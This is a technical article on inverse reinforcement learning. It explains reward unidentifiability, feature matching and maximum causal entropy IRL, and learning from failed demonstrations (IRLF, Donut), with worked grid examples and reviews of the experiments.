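# Inverse reinforcement learning from failed and successful demonstrations, and the time-weighting of states

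## How a reward is inferred from successful behaviour alone

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores each state of a task, or each combination of state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this rule and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible, whereas IRL starts with an expert's recorded attempts and infers a rule that would explain them. Nearly all the early methods used only successful attempts. A smaller line of work, which produced its first full algorithm in 2016, also learns from failed attempts. A recent example, Time-Weighted Contrastive Reward Learning (TW-CRL, 2025), gives states late in an attempt more weight than early ones.

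People can often perform a task without being able to specify a reward for it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the curb and a mild preference for the middle lane, among other things. They doubted that they could write down the right weights, although they could drive well. In practice, engineers adjust such weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Another option is to train a system to copy the expert's action in each state, without using a reward. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, call this behavioural cloning and distinguish it from IRL. But traffic is different every time, and a reward can carry over to situations the expert never met if it is the right one.

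### A grid with a goal and an obstacle

Take a room of fifteen cells, with columns A to C and rows 1 to 5.

| Row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | | obstacle | |
| 4 | | | |
| 3 | start | | goal |
| 2 | | | |
| 1 | | bare floor | |

(The blank cells are bare floor too. B1 has a label because it matters later.)

Each cell is a state. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Moves never fail in this example, whereas in Abbeel and Ng's test grids an action had a 30% chance of failing and producing a random move. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, or demonstration, is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and the horizon $T$ is the number of time steps in it. Here $T = 4$, with steps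 numbered 0 to 3. The states, actions, transition rule, horizon and reward function together form a Markov decision process.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step spent on the goal, −1 for each step on the obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The expert walks from A3 through B3 to C3 and stays there. The total reward for the attempt, called the return, is 2. Most of the literature discounts the return by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the expert's return is $0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539$.

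### Too many rewards fit

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in 2000: given the environment and an optimal policy, find the reward function that makes the policy optimal. Their main theorem, as Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, describes every reward that qualifies. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state, $P_\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ for the same matrix when the agent takes action $a$ everywhere. Then $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

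$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The factor $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the expected discounted return from each state when the agent follows the expert's policy $\pi$. The inequality therefore requires that taking $a$ for one step and then following $\pi$ never yields a higher expected return than following $\pi$ throughout.

These are linear inequalities, and a whole region of rewards satisfies them. The zero reward always does. So does any constant: if every cell of the grid pays $c$, every four-step trajectory returns $3.439c$ whatever the agent does, and the expert's walk is as good as any other. (This relies on all attempts having the same length. If the agent could end an attempt early, a constant reward would favour lingering or hurrying, depending on its sign.)

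Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number only changes the units. Potential shaping is also harmless. It gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory these additions cancel in pairs, and over an unlimited horizon only the start state's number remains, which no action can change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which of these changes cannot be detected from each kind of data, even an unlimited amount of it, and which do not matter for a given use of the reward.

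The obstacle, whose reward $x$ is unknown, is a worse case. In four steps the agent can reach the goal or the obstacle but not both, and it reaches the obstacle at step 3 at the earliest, for a discounted reward of $0.729x$. The expert's walk to the goal therefore remains optimal for every $x$ up to about 2.11. The expert would have walked the same way if the obstacle's reward were −100, 0 or twice the goal's.

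That matters when the agent starts somewhere else. From A5, with more time, there are six shortest routes to the goal, and half of them begin by stepping onto B5. More generally, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards that agree on everything in the demonstrations can lead to different behaviour in states the demonstrations never visit.

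A simulation by Amin and Singh shows how large the error can get. They hid one cell worth 10 and five cells worth 1 in a ten-by-ten maze and tried to recover the values from an agent's optimal policy in a single layout. The best of 1,300 variants still misjudged at least one cell by more than 5. To reduce the error, they watched the same agent in many layouts. They proved that the number of layouts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states if the experimenter can choose the transitions freely, which few people who collect demonstrations can do.

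Ng and Russell chose among the equally good rewards by preference. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, they picked the reward that put the widest gap between the expert's action and the next best one, and they penalised large rewards so that most states got zero. These preferences are sensible, but they add no information about the obstacle.

### Matching features instead of finding the reward

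Abbeel and Ng asked for less. They wanted a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, whatever that reward is. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of measurements of the state and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. The expected return of a policy is then $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$, with

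$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The feature expectation $\mu$ is the average discounted total of each feature over a trajectory. Suppose the grid has three features, which mark whether the agent is on the goal, the obstacle or B1. The expert's feature expectation is (1.539, 0, 0).

If a policy's feature expectation lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its return lies within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every admissible $\theta$ (they cap the sum of the weights' absolute values at 1), including the true one. Nobody needs to know which one that is. Their algorithm gets there by rounds:

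1. Start from an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectation.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

When the loop ends, a mixture of the collected policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each attempt, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a bounded number of rounds and that a bounded number of demonstrations is enough. The second bound is loose, at about 287,000 trajectories for three features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, so it is mainly useful as proof that some finite number is enough. They also state that the weights found along the way need not match the expert's.

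### Maximum causal entropy IRL, step by step

Matching still leaves a choice, because many policies can share one feature expectation. Brian Ziebart and colleagues settled it with the principle of maximum entropy: among all the distributions that fit the data, take the most random. In the form that Gleave and Toyer give, maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the policy that maximises

$$H(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_t(a \mid s_t)\Big]$$

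subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations. The word "causal" means that the entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it knows at the time. Ordinary entropy over whole trajectories would also count the randomness of the environment, and maximising it would push the agent towards gambles with uncertain outcomes.

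To solve the problem, attach a multiplier to each feature's constraint and add the mismatch to the objective:

$$\Lambda(\pi, \theta) = H(\pi) + \theta \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_D\big).$$

For fixed $\theta$, the best policy maximises entropy plus $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$. But $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$ is just the return under the reward $\theta \cdot \phi(s)$, so the multipliers are the reward weights. Setting the derivative with respect to the policy to zero gives the soft Bellman equations, which run backwards from the last step:

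$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big], \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a),$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big).$$

At the last step, $Q$ is $\theta \cdot \phi(s)$. The method uses a smooth version of the maximum over actions that ordinary planning takes, so actions with higher $Q$ get higher probability and no action gets zero probability.

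What remains is to adjust $\theta$. The gradient of $\Lambda$ with respect to $\theta$ is the policy's feature expectation minus the demonstrations', and Gleave and Toyer step against it, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\mu_D - \mu(\pi)\big).$$

A feature's weight increases if the expert collects more of it than the current policy does, and decreases if the expert collects less. The soft Bellman equations are then solved again with the new weights. This procedure is also maximum-likelihood estimation of $\theta$. Under that interpretation, a neural network can replace the weighted sum, but the original feature-matching justification no longer applies.

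On the grid, $\theta$ starts at 0, so all actions are equally likely. The agent is on the goal with probability 0.04 at each of steps 2 and 3, which gives a discounted feature expectation of 0.062, against the expert's 1.539. Three of the 125 possible action sequences reach the obstacle at step 3, for a discounted expectation of 0.0175, against the expert's 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the first update sets the goal's weight to 1.477 and the obstacle's to −0.0175.

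The new weights already change the behaviour substantially. An agent in B3 with one move left now steps right with probability 0.49, up from 0.20, and the chance of standing on the goal at step 2 rises from 4% to 21%. The chance of ending on the obstacle falls from 2.4% to 1.8%, almost entirely because of the goal's weight rather than the obstacle's.

### What the demonstrations leave open

B1, a cell of bare floor, receives the same weight of −0.0175 as the obstacle at B5. It lies as far below the expert's path as the obstacle lies above it, the random policy reaches both cells equally often, and the expert visits neither. Because of this symmetry, the two weights stay equal at every later update and never distinguish the obstacle from bare floor. As the goal's weight grows, the policy strays less and the corrections to both cells shrink towards zero.

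With a horizon of three steps, the agent cannot reach B5, so the obstacle's feature expectation is zero for every policy and its weight stays at the initial value the programmer chose.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) reports a similar effect in a less artificial setting, where a simulated robot had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The expert's reward penalised collisions and so dropped sharply at the obstacle, but the reward that maximum causal entropy IRL learned from the expert's demonstrations was flat there.

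### Discounting already weights time

The factor $\gamma^t$ in the feature expectation makes a visit at step $t$ count $\gamma^t$ times as much as a visit at step 0 in the update for $\theta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fourth state of a demonstration has 73% of the first one's weight, and the hundredth has about 0.003%. Standard IRL with discounting therefore already weights states by time, but it favours early states, while TW-CRL favours later ones.

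This holds only for $\gamma$ below 1. Shiarlis and colleagues sum features without discounting over a fixed horizon, so every step counts equally. Steps also count equally in average-reward formulations, which replace the discounted sum with a long-run average. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses such a formulation for large populations of interacting agents, and still relies on maximum causal entropy to choose among the rewards that fit. The time weights in these methods are not based on where the informative states lie in an attempt. Discounting is part of the definition of the return, and the weighting of demonstrations follows from it.

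### Adversarial imitation

The methods above solve a planning problem after every change of weights, and *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) cites the computation this takes in large domains as a reason to learn a policy directly. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) does this with two neural networks. A discriminator learns to classify state-action pairs as coming from the demonstrations or the learner, and reinforcement learning trains the learner's policy to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. When training ends ideally, the discriminator can no longer separate the two sources and outputs one half everywhere, which leaves a good policy but no usable reward. Adversarial IRL (AIRL, 2018) builds the discriminator from a reward term plus a potential-shaping term so that a reward can remain after training, and Gleave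 and Toyer credit it with scaling to continuous control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Both methods treat every demonstration as an example to imitate, and TW-CRL's experiments use both for comparison.

### Failures as noise

None of these methods can treat a demonstration as a failure. Maximum causal entropy IRL tolerates the expert's suboptimal actions by modelling them as random mistakes. But if one in ten demonstrations on the grid ends on the obstacle, the demonstrations' feature expectation for the obstacle becomes 0.073. This is more than the random policy's 0.0175, so the first update raises the obstacle's weight by 0.055, which increases the inferred reward for visiting it.

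Removing failures first is reasonable when a method imitates every demonstration it receives. Shiarlis and colleagues report that earlier IRL work treated failed demonstrations as noise and filtered them out for robustness. On the grid, this filtering discards the only trajectories that touch B5.

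## The first algorithm to learn from failures, 2011 to 2016

Robotics researchers were the first to use failed demonstrations, as a guide to where a robot should search. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) treated a person's failed attempts at a task as examples of what not to do, and examined two methods that avoid repeating them. Their robot learned a controller rather than a reward function. Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) introduced inverse reinforcement learning from failure (IRLF), which infers a reward function and was, to their knowledge, the first IRL algorithm to learn from both successes and failures.

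### Searching around failed attempts

A person demonstrating a hard task often fails several times before getting it right. Experimenters usually discard those trials and don't report the time they took. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, wanted to use them, partly because the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had shown in 1995 that babies can learn a task after watching only failed attempts. They assume that the person is attempting the task and tries to correct each failure. If so, the parts on which several failed attempts agree are probably right, and the parts that vary are probably wrong in all of them. For example, if two failed throws begin with the same movement and then differ in speed, the robot should keep the beginning and try new speeds.

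To put this into practice, the method fits a mixture of Gaussians to the positions and velocities in the failed attempts. At each position the mixture gives a bell curve, or several, over possible velocities. A robot that learned from successes would move at the average velocity. Here the robot replaces each bell curve, with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, by what Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, call a Donut distribution:

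$$D(x) = \gamma\,N\big(x;\, m,\, \Sigma/r_\alpha^2\big) - (\gamma - 1)\,N\big(x;\, m,\, \Sigma/r_\beta^2\big), \qquad r_\alpha < r_\beta.$$

Here $\gamma$ is 2 and is not a discount factor. The formula doubles a wide bell curve and subtracts a narrower one with the same centre, which lowers the middle. An exploration parameter between 0 and 1 controls how far the middle drops. The parameter is near 0 where the attempts agree, so the most likely velocity is still the demonstrated one. As the attempts disagree more, it approaches 1, the density at the centre falls to zero, and the peaks move out to either side. The robot executes a velocity at one of the peaks, and if the trial fails, the new trajectory is added to the data.

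Grollman and Billard tested this on two tasks, each with two failed demonstrations. The robot had to flip a foam block so that it stood on end, and catapult a ball into a basket. Without a score for its attempts, the robot needed 4.2 trials on average for the block and 6.7 for the basket. They then added a score and compared the method with PoWER, a standard algorithm for improving robot motions through practice. The table gives the mean number of trials to the first success, with standard deviations.

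| Task | Donut | PoWER | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam block | 4.30 ± 0.48 | 4.60 ± 2.17 | 5.2 ± 3.11 |
| Basket | 7.67 ± 0.58 | 11.00 ± 5.29 | 3.50 ± 1.73 |

The difference between the averages is small for so few runs (ten sets of demonstrations for the block and three for the basket). The spread differs more, which Grollman and Billard attribute to the Donut method exploring only where the demonstrations disagree, while PoWER varies every part of the movement equally.

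Both tasks involve a single joint, and the approach had problems with more dimensions. The 2012 article moves the search to the parameters of a whole attempt and puts a low-probability hole at each known failure. It tests several versions on simulated mini-golf and on an abstract search with one correct answer. In one of the hardest cases, the models needed between 13,000 and 274,418 trials after starting from one participant's eight attempts. The best version overall had no holes and searched around the person's last attempt. Grollman and Billard concluded that the robot lacked feedback on whether each new trial was better or worse than the last. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard had more success with the version that has holes. They used it to teach a robot ping-pong from failed demonstrations, and the robot learned faster than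 with a random strategy.

A reward function would supply the missing feedback, but Grollman and Billard doubted that ordinary users could write one. IRL infers it instead.

### Asking a policy to differ from the failures

Shiarlis and colleagues point out that people learning to drive make both good and bad attempts, and that labelling each one a success or a failure is easy even if nobody can write down the reward. Failure can also be easier to demonstrate than success, since a non-expert with a safe simulator can show many ways of going wrong.

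A learner can try to match a successful demonstration, but it is less clear what to do with a failed one, because the whole attempt may have been wrong, or only one aspect of it. IRLF therefore starts from maximum causal entropy IRL, which picks the most random policy that matches the successes' feature expectations, and adds a preference for feature expectations unlike those of the failures. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_F$ be the average undiscounted feature totals in the successes $D$ and the failures $F$. Let $\mu(\pi; D)$ and $\mu(\pi; F)$ be the totals that policy $\pi$ collects on average from the start states of each set.

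The obvious formulation is an inequality for each feature $k$,

$$\big|\mu_{F,k} - \mu_k(\pi; F)\big| > \alpha_k,$$

with the gaps $\alpha_k$ added to the entropy in the objective, so that larger gaps are better. Shiarlis and colleagues rejected this because the constraint is not linear and attempts to linearise it quickly become involved. The difficulty is that a policy can satisfy the inequality from either side, by collecting much more of the feature than the failures or much less. The allowed values form two separate ranges with a forbidden gap between them, and with $K$ features there are up to $2^K$ combinations of sides to consider.

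Their second attempt dropped the constraint and added $\theta \cdot (\mu(\pi; F) - \mu_F)$ to the objective, where $\theta$ is a parameter vector to optimise along with the policy. (In IRLF, $\theta$ is only an auxiliary vector, and the reward weights are called $w$.) This couples $\theta$ to the policy, so the algorithm would have to recompute the feature expectation every time the policy changed during planning.

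The version they adopted gives the difference its own name, $z$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\theta,\,z}\; H(\pi) + \theta \cdot z - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

subject to

$$\mu(\pi; D) = \mu_D, \qquad \mu(\pi; F) - \mu_F = z.$$

The first constraint comes from ordinary IRL. The second defines $z$ and excludes no policy. The product $\theta \cdot z$ favours a large difference from the failures, and the last term keeps $\theta$ from growing without limit. The larger the constant $\lambda$, the less the failures count.

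### Deriving the updates

Attach multipliers $w^D$ and $w^F$ to the two constraints:

$$L = H(\pi) + \theta \cdot z - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + w^D \cdot \big(\mu(\pi; D) - \mu_D\big) + w^F \cdot \big(\mu(\pi; F) - \mu_F - z\big).$$

The derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $z - \lambda\theta$, and the derivative with respect to $z$ is $\theta - w^F$. Setting both to zero gives $\theta = w^F$ and $z = \lambda w^F$. Substituting these back removes $\theta$ and $z$:

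$$L = H(\pi) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w^F\rVert^2 + w^D \cdot \big(\mu(\pi; D) - \mu_D\big) + w^F \cdot \big(\mu(\pi; F) - \mu_F\big).$$

(The version of this line printed in the paper omits the term $\theta \cdot z$, but the gradient the paper uses afterwards is correct.)

For fixed multipliers, the policy now has to maximise entropy plus two weighted feature totals. Shiarlis and colleagues combine them into one reward,

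$$R(s,a) = (w^D + w^F) \cdot \phi(s,a),$$

and solve the same soft Bellman equations as before. This step has a hidden condition. It takes a single probability of reaching each state out of both totals, which is exact only if the successes and the failures start from the same distribution of states. With different start states, the combined reward is a reasonable rule of thumb that no longer follows from the objective.

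The gradient for $w^D$ is $\mu(\pi; D) - \mu_D$, so its update is the same step as in ordinary IRL. The gradient for $w^F$ is $\mu(\pi; F) - \mu_F - \lambda w^F$. Setting it to zero gives a closed form:

$$w^F = \frac{\mu(\pi; F) - \mu_F}{\lambda}.$$

If the policy collects less of a feature than the failures did, the feature's failure weight is negative and the next policy will collect still less. If the policy collects more, the weight is positive. The full algorithm runs as follows:

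1. Compute $\mu_D$ and $\mu_F$, and count how often each start state occurs in each set.
2. Set $w^F$ to zero and $w^D$ to random values.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the reward $(w^D + w^F) \cdot \phi$.
4. Compute the new policy's feature expectation from each set's start states.
5. Update $w^D$ by a gradient step and $w^F$ by the closed form.
6. If $\lambda$ is still above a chosen floor, multiply it by a factor below 1. Return to step 3 until the weights settle.

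Shrinking $\lambda$ is called annealing. Without it, performance may oscillate, because $w^D$ moves in small steps while $w^F$ can jump. Osa and colleagues write in their survey that, with a large initial $\lambda$, the procedure first finds good weights for the successes and then accounts for the failures.

The algorithm uses only average totals from the successful and failed demonstrations. It has no record of when an attempt went wrong, so a collision at step 2 counts as much as one at step 50.

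### One update on the grid

In the fifteen-cell room, the successful demonstration is the expert's walk through B3 to the goal. A failed demonstration also starts at A3 and passes through B3, but then turns up through B4 and ends on the obstacle at B5. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only two features: visits to B3, which occur in both demonstrations, and visits to the obstacle, which occur only in the failed one. All weights start at zero, so the first policy is random. The example sets $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$.

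| | Visits to B3 | Visits to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 0 |
| Failure | 1 | 1 |
| Random policy | 0.44 | 0.024 |
| $w^D$ after one update | 0.56 | −0.024 |
| $w^F$ after one update | −0.056 | −0.098 |
| Total weight | 0.504 | −0.122 |

The obstacle's weight is five times as negative as the successes alone would make it. B1, the cell of bare floor that ordinary IRL could not tell apart from the obstacle, also comes out differently. The failure never visited B1, so with a third feature for that cell its failure weight would be 0.024/10, or +0.0024. (The sign shows a weakness of the approach, since the reward for visiting B1 rises slightly just because the failed attempt did not go there.)

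The shared feature, B3, is what Shiarlis and colleagues call a partial failure. The failed attempt was right to pass through B3, but the failure weight of −0.056 penalizes doing so. The policy for the new weights visits B3 0.73 times on average, which narrows the gap to the failure from 0.56 to 0.27, so the second update weakens the failure weight for B3 to −0.027. For the obstacle, the gap stays near 1 and the failure weight stays at −0.098. As the policy approaches the successes on a shared feature, it also approaches the failures, and the closed form gives a failure weight near zero.

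A small $\lambda$ makes the early updates less steady. With $\lambda = 1$ from the start, the first update gives B3 a success weight of 0.56 and a failure weight of −0.56, which cancel. The total weight over the first six updates is 0, 0.56, 1.12, 1.35, 1.11 and 0.67, and it oscillates around its final value of about 0.85. With $\lambda = 10$, the first two totals are 0.50 and 0.80.

### What the failures can change

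IRLF's objective becomes easier to interpret once $\theta$ is out of the way. For any fixed $z$, the expression $\theta \cdot z - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is largest at $\theta = z/\lambda$, where it equals $\lVert z\rVert^2/2\lambda$. The problem is therefore to maximise

$$H(\pi) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\big\lVert \mu(\pi; F) - \mu_F \big\rVert^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mu(\pi; D) = \mu_D.$$

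If the successes and failures share their start states, then $\mu(\pi; F)$ and $\mu(\pi; D)$ are the same quantity, which the constraint fixes at $\mu_D$. The second term becomes $\lVert\mu_D - \mu_F\rVert^2/2\lambda$ for every policy that satisfies the constraint. This term is constant, so it does not affect which policy is best, and the optimal policy is the one that ordinary IRL finds from the successes alone.

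The update rules lead to the same conclusion. Write $w$ for the total weight $w^D + w^F$ and $\pi_n$ for the policy after $n$ updates. With shared start states and a fixed $\lambda$, the change at every update after the first is

$$w_{n+1} - w_n = \alpha\big(\mu_D - \mu(\pi_n)\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\mu(\pi_n) - \mu(\pi_{n-1})\big).$$

The failures' average $\mu_F$ cancels out, so it shifts the weights only at the first update and when annealing changes $\lambda$. The gradient steps on $w^D$ then gradually undo the shift. The second term reinforces the latest change in the policy, which explains the swings when $\lambda$ is small.

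In the grid, with $\lambda = 1$ and a feature for B1, the first update puts the obstacle's total weight 1 below B1's. Later updates gradually undo this. After 60 updates the difference is about 0.6, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. It never quite reaches zero, because the successful demonstrations never visit either cell and no finite weight makes a soft policy avoid a cell entirely.

The argument also bears on convexity, the property that lets a solver be sure it has found the best solution. A convex maximisation problem needs a concave objective, but the squared distance is a convex term, so the general problem need not be convex. The accepted manuscript's abstract describes the formulation by Shiarlis and colleagues as "remaining convex", but the published abstract omits the phrase. The phrase is accurate when start states are shared and matching is exact, but the failures then make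 no difference.

Failures can still help in a few ways, one of which is by starting from a different state than the successes. With a horizon of three steps, successes that start at A3 leave the obstacle's weight at its initial value. Suppose a failed attempt starts at A5, steps onto B5 and stays, making two visits to the obstacle. The random policy makes 0.4 visits from A5, so with $\lambda = 10$ the first failure weight is −0.16. Later corrections from the successes don't remove this weight, because the obstacle's feature total from A3 is always zero.

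This example also covers weights that the successes leave undetermined, though failures from the same start states would rarely determine them. A weight is undetermined when every policy collects the same amount of its feature, so a failed attempt from the same start collects that amount too. Failures could still help if they had their own features. IRLF allows different feature sets for successes and failures, and the matching constraint does not apply to a feature that appears only in the failure set. Shiarlis and colleagues left that option for future work.

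The remaining way for failures to affect the reward is for training to stop before convergence. On the two-feature grid, ordinary IRL would need roughly 90 updates to bring the obstacle's weight to −1, while IRLF with $\lambda = 1$ needs only one. If training stops after a few dozen updates, the failures have made a real difference to the reward, even with shared start states.

### Simulated navigation

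Shiarlis and colleagues first tested IRLF in a simulated room where a robot must reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. The obstacle keeps its direction and reappears on the opposite side when it leaves the grid. Twenty yes-or-no features record the robot's horizontal and vertical distance from the target and from the obstacle.

They wrote two reward functions by hand, one for success and one for failure, and computed the demonstrations from the maximum-entropy policies for each. The "failed" demonstrations are therefore the competent behaviour of an agent with a bad goal, such as hitting the obstacle. They are not botched attempts at the real task of the kind that Grollman and Billard studied. Three scenarios varied the two rewards:

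| Scenario | Success reward | Failure reward |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | reach the target, avoid the obstacle | hit the obstacle |
| Overlapping | reach the target, avoid the obstacle | hit the obstacle, reach the target |
| Complementary | reach the target | hit the obstacle |

Each learned policy then ran from new start states and was scored on two returns, which should be high under the success reward and low under the failure reward. The method was compared with ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL over 60 iterations and 20 runs.

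IRLF scored higher than ordinary IRL on the success reward in all three scenarios. The overlapping scenario is the most relevant to partial failures, since half of the behavior in its failed demonstrations is correct, and IRLF still benefited from them. It still headed for the target quickly, although this raised its score on the failure reward. In the contrasting scenario, the two methods scored about the same on the failure reward, because a policy that imitates the successes already avoids the obstacle. In the complementary scenario, the successes contain no information about avoiding the obstacle, and IRLF scored lower than ordinary IRL on the failure reward, which is the desired result. Annealing made IRLF more stable in all three scenarios. It slowed learning in the contrasting and complementary scenarios, while in the overlapping scenario it sped up early learning but led to a slightly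 lower final score.

In the complementary scenario, IRLF scored better on the failure reward than the successful demonstrations did. From the training start states, a policy that matched the successes exactly would get the same score as them, because the failure reward uses the same features. The tests used other start states, so the result suggests but does not prove that the matching was incomplete. Each run also sampled one set of five start states and computed both kinds of demonstration from it, and in that case failures cannot change the optimal policy. IRLF's advantage therefore probably arose because 60 iterations were too few for the methods to converge.

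Another test in the contrasting scenario used 5, 50, 200 and 2,000 start states for the successes, while the failures kept five. Even at 2,000, IRLF stayed closer than ordinary IRL to the expert's return. With unequal sets of start states, the failures can affect the final reward as well as how training reaches it, so this result depends less on when training stops. It also weakens the idea that failures only compensate for a shortage of successes, at least for failures as clear-cut as these.

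Shiarlis and colleagues also plotted the learned rewards for a stationary obstacle. IRLF's map dipped at the obstacle and in the neighbouring cells, much like the true reward, while ordinary IRL's map was flat. With IRLF's map, unlike the flat one, a planner that starts next to the obstacle would get a higher reward by moving away.

### The factory task

The second test was a standard planning problem in which an agent shapes, cleans, paints and joins two parts, A and B, as cheaply as possible. Operations can have side effects, and some have to come before others. The problem has 512 states and 10 actions, and the learners used five features, with these weights in the two hidden rewards:

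| Feature | Success reward | Failure reward |
|---|---|---|
| A clean | 0.1 | 1 |
| B clean | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A painted | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B painted | 0.2 | 0 |
| Parts joined | 0.4 | −2 |

The failing agent correctly cleans and paints part A but avoids joining the parts, the most valuable step, so this task is another case of partial failure. Over 15 runs of 30 iterations, IRLF reached a higher return than ordinary IRL on the success reward, close to the original policy's return, and a lower return on the failure reward.

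### The telepresence robot

The last experiment used recordings of a telepresence robot, which a person drives remotely to talk to people in another room. An expert drove it towards one person while avoiding another, who was standing or walking, in a socially appropriate way. A motion-capture system recorded 47 of these trajectories in an area of five by five metres. For safety, the 59 failed trajectories came from a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. The resulting model had 837,808 states and 1,401 features.

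Polite driving has no true reward to score the learned policies against. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore applied ordinary IRL separately to the 47 expert trajectories and the 59 failed ones, and treated the two learned rewards as the true ones. They generated new demonstrations from these rewards and trained both methods on them. Sample trajectories from the reward learned from expert trajectories looked human-like, while those from the reward learned from failures looked inappropriate.

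Averaged over six runs of 30 iterations, IRLF did substantially better than ordinary IRL on the success reward, with or without annealing, and about the same on the failure reward. Without annealing it oscillated but still converged. The experiment shows that IRLF can handle a large problem whose rewards have realistic shapes. It is weaker evidence about social navigation, because the success reward had been derived with IRL and no person judged the policies that IRLF learned. Shiarlis and colleagues never ran a learned policy on the robot and listed this as future work.

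None of the failures in the three domains came from someone who was trying to succeed. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues came closer in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where the failures were the learner's own unsuccessful attempts to reach intermediate goals in grid mazes and a car-parking task. They applied IRLF's two updates to a neural-network reward, and their method needed fewer demonstration steps than ordinary maximum entropy IRL. But the method also received intermediate goals and extra demonstrations from a person, and Pan and colleagues did not test it without the failures, so how much the failures contributed is unknown.

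## Other ways to use a failed trajectory, 2016 to 2026

IRLF compares the average features of a policy with those of the failures. Other methods treat a failed trajectory as a low-scoring example, as the worse of a compared pair, or as a set of states and actions to avoid. None of these methods takes as input the time at which the trajectory went wrong.

### Scores and rankings

In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) ask a person to give each attempt a single numerical score rather than perform the task. The method assumes that this score is the discounted sum of the person's hidden rewards, plus some error. A failed attempt is then one with a low total reward, and the learner can use the score to estimate how low.

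If the reward is $w \cdot \phi(s)$, the score of trajectory $i$ should be $w \cdot m_i$, where $m_i = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)$. With the vectors $m_i$ as the rows of a matrix $M$ and the scores in a list $v$, the weights come from linear regression:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \lVert Mw - v \rVert.$$

The method of Burchfiel and colleagues needs no planning until the reward is known, but it needs at least as many independent trajectories as features to find a unique set of feature weights. With fewer trajectories, it uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero by penalising the sum of their absolute values.

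They also proved that if the judge's error is at most $\delta$ and the regression's error is at most $\varepsilon$, a policy that is optimal for the learned weights falls short of the true optimum by at most $2(\delta + \varepsilon)$. The bound requires the feature expectations of both this policy and the truly optimal one to be weighted averages of the scored trajectories. A set of failures will rarely satisfy this condition, since no average of attempts that missed the goal includes time spent on the goal.

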